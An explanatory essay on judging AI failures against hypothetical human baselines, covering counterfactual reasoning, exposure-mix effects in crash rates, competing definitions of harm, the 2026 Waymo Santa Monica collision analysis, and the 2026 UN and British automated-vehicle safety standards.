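# Judging AI failures against a hypothetical human: how the comparison is made and how it misleads

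## What it means to ask what a human would have done

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, read medical scans and write software, and they sometimes fail. People commonly judge such a failure by comparing it with what a human would have done in the same position. Carmakers, hospitals, software companies, courts and regulators all do this. The measured or modelled human performance they compare the AI with is called the human baseline. The result is often a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, in this case if a human had acted in place of the AI.

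Three invented cases illustrate the comparison. A driverless taxi hits a cyclist who swings out from between two parked vans, and the operator answers that an attentive driver would have hit him too, and at a higher speed. A program that reads mammograms misses a small tumour. The hospital shows the same images to three radiologists, and two also miss it. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, changes and runs software with little step-by-step direction, deletes a customer's database table while clearing out old files. Its maker replies that human engineers mistakenly delete tables more often per thousand changes than the agent does.

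There is a decent reason for making such replies, though they can also be excuses. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft technical standards, assumes that every product carries some residual risk. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and it allows people to judge what is tolerable by comparison with similar products. For an AI that takes over a job, the nearest comparison is usually the person who did the job before. If a driverless taxi is not used, someone else drives the passenger home, which carries its own risks. A United Nations forum took this approach to cars in June 2026, when it approved rules requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

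The argument is weaker where the AI replaces nobody, such as when it reads a scan that no doctor would have had time to read. It also doesn't mean the public can never ask for better than human performance. The ISO/IEC guide tells standards writers to review the tolerable level when new technology makes further improvement affordable.

### Three forms of the comparison

The taxi operator made a single-case comparison, which judges what a human would have done in one particular event. The driverless-taxi company Waymo made one after its car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The maker of the coding agent made a rate comparison, which sets how often the AI fails per mile, patient or task against how often humans do. A favourable rate doesn't establish what a human would have done in a particular event. Perhaps any engineer would have left that particular table alone,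 but the agent could still have the better overall record.

The remaining form is a test in which people and AI do the same tasks and researchers score both. In medicine this is the reader study, which measures doctors' accuracy by having them interpret a fixed set of past cases. The hospital with its three radiologists ran a reader study with only one case, which is weak as a reader study but fairly good as a single-case comparison. The human half of a same-task test is easy to do badly, even though giving everyone identical material makes these tests look like the cleanest option. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) complained that machine-learning researchers had no agreed framework for the human half.

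Researchers sometimes score an AI against an answer key and call a high mark "human-level" without having tested any humans. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive remarks they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the items called for social or moral judgement, so there is little reason to expect the same gap in tumour detection. But on a set like this, a system that scored 75% would look mediocre against the answer key even though it had beaten the human average.

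### The five parts of a claim

Epidemiologists ran into the underlying difficulty long ago. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, points out that "the effect of smoking a pack a day" has no meaning until someone names the alternative. Relative to not smoking, a pack a day can cause lung cancer. Relative to two packs a day, it can prevent it. "The AI did worse than a human" is incomplete in the same way, and anyone who makes the claim needs to state five things:

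1. Who the human is. The reference human, the particular kind of person the baseline stands for, might be an average driver, with the drunk and the drowsy averaged in, or an alert professional.
2. When the human takes over. The starting point is the moment in the event from which the hypothetical human replaces the AI, with everything earlier left as it was. Put a person at the taxi's wheel half a second before the cyclist appears and there is nothing left to do. Ten seconds earlier, the same person might have slowed down for the vans.
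3. Under what conditions. A radiologist with the patient's earlier scans and a colleague next door is a better radiologist than the same one with thirty seconds per image.
4. Over which situations: this one event, or some range of roads, patients or programming jobs.
5. By what measure of failure. The coding agent's maker might count every deleted table, or only those without a backup.

Clinical trials have a comparable discipline. According to *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025), drug companies have widely adopted a framework that defines what a trial estimates by five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and the handling of events that interrupt the plan. The two lists don't match item by item, but both are meant to stop two people from using the same sentence for two different quantities.

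Researchers disagree about how much detail a hypothetical needs to support a causal claim. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that "had this person been thinner" is too vague to support any, because people can reach a given body weight by exercise or by liposuction, with different effects on mortality. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) quotes this reasoning and rejects it because it would stop researchers from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes at all, despite decades of success in doing so. For human baselines, a middle course seems right. The comparison can omit details that wouldn't affect the outcome, but it has no definite answer if it leaves open the hypothetical driver's reaction time or the starting point, since either can change "would have crashed" to "would have stopped".

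### How the mix of situations changes a rate

For rate comparisons the fourth part of the claim does more damage than it seems it should, and a little notation makes this visible. Let $s$ stand for a type of situation, $p(s)$ for the share of all miles, patients or tasks that fall into it, and $f(s)$ for the chance of failing there. The overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s)$$

that is, the chance of failure in each situation, weighted by how often the situation comes up. Suppose an AI and a human drive equally well, with one crash per million miles on motorways and five per million in city streets, but the AI's owner sends it mostly onto motorways.

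| | Crashes per million miles, AI and human alike ($f$) | Human's share of miles ($p$) | AI's share of miles ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| City streets | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Overall rate ($R$) | | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The AI crashes less than half as often per mile as the human, even though it is no better a driver. If its crash rate were 50% higher in both places, at 1.5 and 7.5, it would be a worse driver than the human, yet its overall rate would be only 2.1, well below the human's 3.0. Computing both overall rates with the same $p$ corrects the comparison. On the human's mix of roads, the worse AI would have 4.5 crashes per million miles.

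Exposure is the amount and mix of miles, patients or tasks over which someone counts failures. Matching it is hard because even a category like "city streets" is a mixture of conditions. If the AI drives only in dry weather, the $f$ for city streets hides a difference in $p$ within that category.

### The human nobody can observe

Single-case comparisons have a deeper problem that no amount of data can remove. The statistician Paul Holland named it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome in case $u$ under one treatment and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome in the same case under another. The causal effect is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe both. The taxi was driving when the cyclist swung out, so nobody can observe what a person would have done at that moment on that street.

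Holland saw two ways around this, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. The first is to estimate an average instead of an individual effect, by exposing some units to one treatment and other units to the other and comparing the means. Rate comparisons follow this logic. The second is to assume that a different unit, or the same unit at another time, is similar enough to stand in for the missing outcome. Every single-case comparison does this, and the stand-in may be a computer model of a driver, a panel of experts, or whatever a judge or juror can picture.

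Some fields can find a better stand-in for the hypothetical human than others. Another radiologist can read the same mammogram the program read, and an engineer can attempt the coding agent's job on a copy of the database. Neither is quite the person who would have been on duty that day, but each faces much of the same case. After a collision, though, someone has to reconstruct the event, and the driver in the reconstruction has only the reflexes that the modeller gave him.

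Imagining what a human would have done is the least reliable substitute for knowing, and some evidence suggests that it tends to favor the human. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* examined accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. People spontaneously imagined the occupant having more control and concluded that this person would have prevented or avoided the crash. They then held the company more liable than either the maker or the driver of an ordinary car. Professional training may not prevent this. In Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances, though that result alone doesn't show that they were imagining a better driver.

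### Doing worse than a human, and causing harm

We can know what a human would have done and still disagree about whether the AI harmed anyone. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hospital whose scan-reading system is more accurate overall than humans but occasionally overlooks an operable tumour. A patient with such a tumour dies. Suppose his family and the hospital agree that he would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The family says the system harmed him. The hospital may answer that using the system is the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. More evidence about the scan wouldn't settle the dispute, because they disagree about what to compare the death with.

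In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm relative to a stated default action. On the standard philosophical account, an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with the default action. Harm is then the expected loss of wellbeing compared with the default, given what actually happened, and cases in which the person was better off count as zero instead of cancelling the losses.

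Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone it fails to save would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

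How much harm an action did depends on the default action it is compared with. Suppose a doctor leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. If the guidelines called for a treatment that had a 60% chance of curing the patient, giving that treatment is the natural default, and the doctor did considerable harm. A passer-by with no duty of care who also did nothing did no harm, because the default for a passer-by is to do nothing. Likewise, an AI that misses a tumour may have done grave harm if the default is a radiologist's reading, but none if the default is that nobody reads the scan.

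Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. They argue that a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has harmed the patient, yet the measured harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default. They instead use a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect, and count an action as harmful if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues reply that the default for the allergic patient should be "no treatment". That works, but it also concedes that the result depends heavily on which default the analyst chooses.

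Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) also reports different harm rates for the same two treatments. Treatments 1 and 2 harm 16% and 20% of patients respectively, compared with 0% and 10% in Richens and colleagues' analysis. The rates differ partly because Beckers and colleagues compare the treatments with each other as well as with doing nothing. Of the 20% of patients who die under treatment 1, four in five would have lived under treatment 2, which gives the 16%.

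In one example, an automated car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its rules allow the occupant, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. If the fence and the collision were the only options, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse, and the manufacturer can call that justified. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle and come away unhurt. If the comparison includes this hypothetical human driver, and we believe Bob about how he would have driven, the manufacturer loses its justification.

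Under Beckers and colleagues' approach, an AI can also be judged harmful when no human could have done better. Richens and colleagues object with the example of a drowning soldier whose officer stays on the bank. An enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier, but if the officer had swum out, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues allow an analyst to imagine the rescue while still assuming that the second sharpshooter doesn't fire, which means the officer harmed a man nobody could have saved. Richens and colleagues think this is plainly wrong. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to defend an AI by saying that a human would have done no better.

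Failure rates also can't show how many people an AI harmed relative to a human. Suppose a program misses 5 tumours in 100 and radiologists miss 10. The program's five may all be among the radiologists' ten, in which case no patient is worse off with the program. Or the radiologists would have caught all five, in which case five patients are worse off and ten others are better off. The two rates are the same in both cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines this problem in tools that narrow a person's choice to a short list of answers. Such tools raise average accuracy, but someone who would have been right alone may go wrong with the list. Estimating how often that happens from people's unaided answers required an assumption that the paper describes as unverifiable. A weaker assumption,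 which experiments can check, gave only a bound on how often it happens.

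## Choosing the moment at which the human takes over

The moment at which the human takes over can decide a single-case comparison regardless of the human's skill, because the hypothetical driver inherits the AI's speed, its position in the lane and any mistakes it has already made. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and the human takes over a tenth of a second before the impact. The human crashes too, so the car looks blameless. If the human takes over before the trip, they can choose another road and avoid the crash. We learn little from either comparison about how well the car drove. Real disputes fall between these extremes, and the best-documented example is the collision between a Waymo car and a child in Santa Monica.

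### The collision in Santa Monica

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the facts in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. It turned left, empty, onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went towards the front of the vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

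The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The day was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, a statement about the crash, Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit. The model is a reference driver model, which simulates on a computer how a stated kind of human driver would respond to a conflict.

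The NTSB's report confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact. Waymo's crash report to the regulator, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces, lists 6 mph, but that figure also comes from the company. The 14 mph is harder to check, and The Robot Report noted that Waymo had released no video. In the version of the statement quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the words "peer-reviewed" link to a Waymo post from 2022. Reviewers may have approved the model, but they can't have approved its application to a crash that happened more than three years later.

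The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, is instead investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary of the investigation opened on 28 January, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency also plans to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

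In an information request that Waymo reproduced in its written reply, NHTSA asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed, acceleration and planned path. It also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children. At 17 mph a car covers nearly 230 metres in 30 seconds, so the video should include the turn onto 24th Street and perhaps the drop-off at the school. Waymo's comparison seems to begin much later, when the girl came into view, probably little more than a second before the car hit her.

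Both investigations still appear to be open. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report on 3 March. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation without reporting an outcome.

### What a few miles per hour would change

Some simple physics shows how much depends on the speed at the starting point. The calculation below is an illustration and doesn't reconstruct the crash. It assumes that:

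- the Waymo and the human both approach at 17 mph, and hit the girl at 6 and 14 mph respectively;
- after a reaction time at constant speed, each brakes at a steady 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road;
- the girl appears at the same distance whatever the car's speed, and stays in its path.

A driver travelling at speed $v$ who reacts after $t$ seconds covers $vt$ before the brakes take effect. Slowing from $v$ to an impact speed $u$ at a deceleration of $a$ then takes a further $(v^2-u^2)/2a$. The distance to the girl when she appears is therefore

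$$D = vt + \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2a}$$

Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres of braking, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. The Waymo must have started braking about 2.3 metres sooner than the simulated human. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, so on these assumptions the whole advantage that Waymo described amounts to reacting 0.3 seconds faster.

If the human reacts in 0.8 seconds, they travel 6.1 metres before braking and 1.3 metres while braking, so the girl was about 7.4 metres away when she appeared. This implies that the Waymo reacted in 0.5 seconds. The same equation gives the impact speeds for other approach speeds if the distance stays at 7.4 metres.

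| Approach speed | Impact speed, human reacting in 0.8 s | Impact speed, Waymo reacting in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |
| 15 mph | 9 mph | stops in time |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | just under 20 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 22 mph |

At equal speeds the Waymo always does at least as well as the human. But a human approaching at less than about 13.5 mph stops in time, and the real Waymo did not. A human approaching at 15 mph hits the girl at about 9 mph, harder than the Waymo did. The comparison switches from favoring the human to favoring the Waymo at an approach speed of around 14 mph, only 3 mph below the Waymo's own.

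Waymo's statement doesn't give the speed at which its simulated human approached. The phrase "in this same situation" suggests that the human started at 17 mph, as the Waymo did, and the simulated impact at 14 mph is consistent with that. If so, the comparison shows that the car reacted faster than an attentive human, but it assumes that the human would have been driving just as fast.

The threshold of 13.5 mph changes little with the assumptions about the driver, staying between about 13 and 15 mph for reaction times from 0.8 to 1.5 seconds and braking from 5 to 8 m/s². A slower reaction time has little effect because it also means that the girl must have been further away, or the simulated human would have hit her at more than 14 mph. Treating the girl as a fixed obstacle is a bigger simplification. She came from the Waymo's left and met it near its right headlight, so she had crossed most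 of the car's width, and a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her.

The choice of 17 mph doesn't always favour the company, either. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. The last row of the table supports this, since a human driver at the legal limit of 25 mph reaches the girl before the brakes take effect.

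The 15 mph row is more awkward for Waymo because its own car, with its implied reaction time, would have stopped at that speed. On these figures, the car was only about 5 metres past the end of the 15 mph zone when the girl appeared. Ordinary acceleration could have added 2 mph over that distance. Alternatively, the car may have been above 15 mph inside the zone, or it may have been holding its speed well below the new limit out of caution. The speed record that NHTSA requested should distinguish these three possibilities.

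### How far back to go

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks that comparisons like Waymo's start too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that the car should be compared with a competent and careful driver, one who adapts to visible risk. Such a driver slows down near a school at drop-off time before any child runs out, because it is ordinary for children to run out there. A model that begins when the child becomes visible leaves out this earlier caution. It can show that a crash was unavoidable from that moment on, but the company's claim sounds as though it covers the whole approach.

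In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman also says that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. That supports his view that judgement matters as well as reaction speed, although the two groups also differ in when and where they drive.

Koopman's argument doesn't establish that the Waymo was careless. He acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether the car had adapted to its surroundings, but he gives the company no credit for this because it would presumably have told the most favourable story it could. The NTSB report, published after he wrote, put the car 8 mph below the limit. That counts somewhat against his picture of a robot that drives at the posted speed until a collision is imminent. But the car had just turned a corner and left a slower zone, so it may not have reached its intended speed, and its low speed isn't strong evidence of caution.

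Moving the starting point back also creates a problem, because a driver may then avoid the crash only by luck. Suppose two human drivers start level with the Waymo, 30 metres before the point it had reached when the girl appeared. One, driving at 13 mph, is about 7 metres behind the Waymo when she appears and has plenty of room to stop. The other, driving at 25 mph, has already passed the place where she crosses. The faster driver avoids this crash, but on another morning might have met her with no time to brake.

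For this reason it makes sense to hold the encounter fixed and vary the driver's caution, as in the table. The comparison then measures how prepared each driver was for a child at a given distance, and ignores who happened to be there when she ran out. This convention gives up some realism, because a driver who slows down arrives later.

Koopman starts the comparison even earlier, at the choice of route. He told Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different one, and he suggests that Waymo arguably should have avoided school drop-offs. One collision can't show whether that is good advice, because any other route, even a more dangerous one, would have avoided this girl. The decision to send cars past schools at 8:30 in the morning covers thousands of journeys, so a rate comparison suits it better.

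For the driving itself, a sensible starting point is the moment when a careful driver would first have had a reason to act differently. On 24th Street, that was no later than the end of the left turn, when the queue would have come into view.

### An opening door in San Francisco

Koopman's parallel case happened six days earlier, on 17 January, when a robotaxi from Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, struck the driver's door of a parked car in San Francisco. Mission Local (2026) reported that a street-outreach worker who was getting out of the car injured his hand. Zoox said that he had "suddenly opened" the door into the robotaxi's path, and that the robotaxi detected the door and took evasive action, but "contact was unavoidable".

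The worker's manager instead said that the man was closing the door and had his hand on it when the car hit, according to SFist's *Man Claims Self-Driving Zoox Smashed His Hand* (2026). If so, the door was already open. The starting point would then move back to when the robotaxi could first have seen it, and an ordinarily attentive driver might have steered round it. Zoox told Mission Local that it would give regulators its video but would not release it publicly, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

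Even if Zoox's version is correct, Koopman thinks "unavoidable" may be too strong. A careful driver who sees someone finish parking in a busy shopping district expects a door to open and slows down or moves over within the lane. Seeing a person inside a parked car might be enough warning. He adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the robotaxi had such a warning.

This case is weaker than Santa Monica. A man at the end of his break may have been parked for some time, in which case the only warning was a person in the driver's seat. City drivers pass people in parked cars constantly, and slowing sharply for each one would be impractical. It is more reasonable to expect them to move half a metre to the left where there is room. A person who opens a door into traffic may be legally liable for the damage even if a careful driver would have left enough space to miss it.

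### Hindsight and the imagined driver

The obvious reply to Koopman is that every crash looks avoidable afterwards. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by an advocate of driving automation, argues that if people decide what counts as reasonable only after a crash, they can always say the car should have been more careful, and no automated car could ever be cleared of blame.

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a related tendency that psychologists call hindsight bias. Once we know that the girl ran out, 13 mph can seem the obviously correct speed. If she had waited at the kerb, few people would have remembered a car passing at 17 mph.

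Hindsight can distort these judgements, and so can people's choice of which driver to imagine. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* found that people imagined a better driver, an occupant with more control, even though the automated car had not been at fault. They inferred that the technology had stopped the occupant from acting in their own interests, and so they blamed the company. People who distrust automated vehicles were more likely to respond this way.

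Waymo's comparison assumes a human with good reflexes who takes over when the car is already doing 17 mph, whereas the public imagines someone who is in control earlier and uses that control well. The Santa Monica car had no occupant, so anyone who pictures a human there has to imagine both the person and how they would have driven.

The 967 trial judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one, and treated identical injuries as more serious when they came from the self-driving vehicle. Hindsight probably doesn't explain the difference, because knowing how an accident ended should make either kind of driver look more careless.

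### Testing the objection against the scene

A fair test of caution leaves out anything people learned only from the crash. In Santa Monica, that excludes the girl's decision to run. It also excludes her getting out of the car, because her door was on the far side of the queue and the Suburban was probably blocking the Waymo's view. The test can still include the school that the car had just stopped outside, the time of day, the 15 mph zone and the line of vehicles tall enough to hide a child. NHTSA adds the crossing guard and the other children.

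Some of these cues are less clear than early accounts suggested. NHTSA described the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, drawing on video, later described a queue at a stop sign. Cars queuing are a weaker warning than cars that have stopped to let children out. The guard's presence was a sign that children might be crossing, but a driver could also reasonably expect most of them, though not all, to cross with the guard. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said that the girl had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard.

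These cues are still enough to justify slowing down. Changing Lanes, though sympathetic to the objection, also concludes that any experienced driver would have recognised the danger beforehand. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 adds only about four seconds, which seems worthwhile even if no child runs out on the great majority of mornings.

But the cues don't determine how much a driver should slow down, and the result in the illustration depends on that. A human who slowed to 15 mph would have done worse than the Waymo, and one who slowed to 13 would have stopped in time. Either driver could fairly be called careful. Koopman is right that Waymo left out part of the comparison, but it doesn't follow that a competent and careful driver would have avoided the girl.

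Evidence free of hindsight would help here. Traffic engineers could measure how fast people drive past the queue on ordinary school mornings. Researchers could also show the footage, stopped just before the girl appears, to drivers who haven't heard of the crash and ask what speed they would choose. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. That would help establish what happened, but people judging the car's caution should see only what its sensors could detect at the time.

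### Stating the standard in advance

The demand for a standard in advance is stronger than the general complaint about hindsight. Changing Lanes points out that two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong, and that people usually decide whether one of them was careless only after something has happened. An automated car needs its instructions beforehand. If its engineers can't find out what "appropriate caution" requires, a regulator who applies the phrase after a crash is holding them to a standard they couldn't have known.

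The essay also warns that if operators had to justify their cars' speed after every serious incident, their explanations could become informal rules and then grounds for liability. Companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets, even where their cars were safer on average than the people driving there. But the essay leaves open the possibility of judging conduct in context. Pilots and doctors also have discretion, and their professions have developed standards for reviewing how they used it.

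It proposes fixed requirements for obviously dangerous places, such as school zones during operating hours and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault. Engineers would then have something definite to design for, and investigators could examine the car's behaviour before the emergency as well as its braking.

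Santa Monica already had a fixed speed requirement, a 15 mph zone, but the crash happened about 12 metres outside it. The danger from a queue of cars outside a school can extend past the zone's boundary. A better rule might tie the lower speed to the hazard, for example by applying it whenever stopped vehicles block the view near a school at drop-off time. Engineers could program such a rule and regulators could test it before any child ran into the road. They would still have to choose the speed, and the illustration suggests that the choice between 13 and 15 mph can matter a good deal.

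## Choosing which humans to compare with

Waymo compared its car in Santa Monica with a fully attentive driver. The car would have looked even better compared with a driver looking at a phone, as some real drivers do when they pass schools. It would probably have looked worse compared with a bus driver who had worked that street for years.

People who compare an AI with a human usually have one of six reference humans in mind, though they don't always say so.

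| Reference human | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| The average person doing the task | How does the AI compare with what happens now, carelessness included? |
| A sober, attentive person | Does it do as well as someone who is fit for the task and trying to do it properly? |
| A competent professional | Does it meet the standard we expect of someone paid to do the work? |
| A specialist | Could it handle the cases that other professionals refer onwards? |
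| The best person available | How much better could the work be done? |
| The person the AI would replace | Will results improve if we use it here? |

Anyone who compares an AI with an average person needs to say which people the average covers. An average across all drivers includes those who are tired or drunk, but the average radiologist has passed years of examinations, and the average adult can't read a mammogram at all.

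The best person available is a hard standard to define, because the best of a thousand radiologists is probably better than the best of ten. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use the 99th percentile of a human sample as their most demanding example. They consider requiring the AI to match the top scorer, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

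The person the AI would replace is the most useful comparison for predicting the effects of deployment, but is often the hardest to identify. Without the driverless taxi, a passenger might have taken an ordinary taxi, caught a bus or driven home after three drinks. An AI can improve on what it replaces and still fall below any standard we would set for a human. A driverless taxi that drove only slightly better than a drunk driver would be safer than letting the passenger drive home drunk, but few people would want a regulator to license it.

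### What an average hides

Suppose that a hundred people each drive a million miles. Ninety of them have one crash each and the other ten have 15 each. That makes 240 crashes, or a mean of 2.4 per million miles. An automated system that has 1.8 crashes per million miles crashes 25% less often than the mean. Its maker can truthfully advertise it as safer than the average driver, even though it crashes more often than ninety of the hundred drivers.

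Whether the system prevents crashes depends on who hands over the wheel.

| Drivers the system replaces | Crashes before | Crashes after |
|---|---|---|
| All one hundred | 240 | 180 |
| Only the ninety safer drivers | 240 | 312 |
| Only the ten riskier drivers | 240 | 108 |

The system reduces crashes if the riskier drivers account for more than about 6% of the miles it takes over. A taxi service that is busy when the bars close might easily exceed that share, but a system sold as an option on expensive family cars might not.

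The word "average" is also ambiguous, because it can mean an average over drivers or over miles driven. Suppose the ten riskier drivers each cover only half a million miles, at the same crash rate. The hundred drivers then have 165 crashes in 95 million miles, or 1.74 per million miles, but the mean of their individual rates is still 2.4. The system's rate of 1.8 is better than the mean for drivers and slightly worse than the rate for all miles driven. Crash statistics normally give the rate per mile.

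Researchers can't avoid all this by using only the ninety safer drivers as the baseline, because crashes are too rare to show which drivers those are. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at the safer rate will have a crash about once in 83 years. In a typical year the whole group would have about three crashes, and more than a third of those would involve the safer drivers, because there are so many of them. Most of the riskier drivers would finish the year without a crash. One person's crash record is therefore weak evidence of how well that person drives, and lawmakers who want a good driver as their standard tend to describe the driver's conduct instead.

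### The competent and careful driver in the UN rules

The rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 take this approach. They consist of two regulations, because countries regulate cars under two different treaties. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where a regulator must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a shared technical standard under a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

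The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) quotes the key sentence of the draft UN Regulation, which requires an automated driving system, "as a general concept", to provide safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The global technical regulation uses the same reference human. Its January draft required a system to pose no unreasonable risk to safety and to drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

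UN News shortened this to "a competent human driver". The shorter version doesn't require the driver to be careful, so it also omits the early caution that Koopman thought was missing from Waymo's comparison.

Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, established the global technical regulation by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

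Neither instrument defines the competent and careful driver numerically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative thresholds. The manufacturer instead submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Regulators can then demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. UN Regulation 157, an older and narrower rule for motorway driving, did provide two driver models for separating preventable collisions from unpreventable ones, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes.

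Guidance on the new rules is still in draft. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard, with allowance for national differences. The manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours, or do both, and no approach would be presumed better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption.

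This flexibility means that one company could model a driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds and another a driver who takes 1.2, and both could call their driver competent and careful. The regulator can reject a weak choice, but it will still be judging an argument based on a human the company chose. Publishing the assumed driver's reaction time, braking and approach speed would at least let outsiders see when two companies had used different drivers.

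### Britain's unfinished standard

British courts already judge human drivers against a hypothetical "careful and competent" driver. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a page introducing research for the government, calls this the legal benchmark for human driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends it to machines. The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

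The first aim compares the system with a good driver, and the second compares it with whoever would otherwise have been on the road. The invented system with 1.8 crashes per million miles would meet the second aim if it replaced all hundred drivers, but it would fail the first if the ninety safer drivers are the careful and competent ones.

The principles are not yet in force. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, in the consultation that quotes the UN wording. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reported that the consultation would run until 9 September and that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027.

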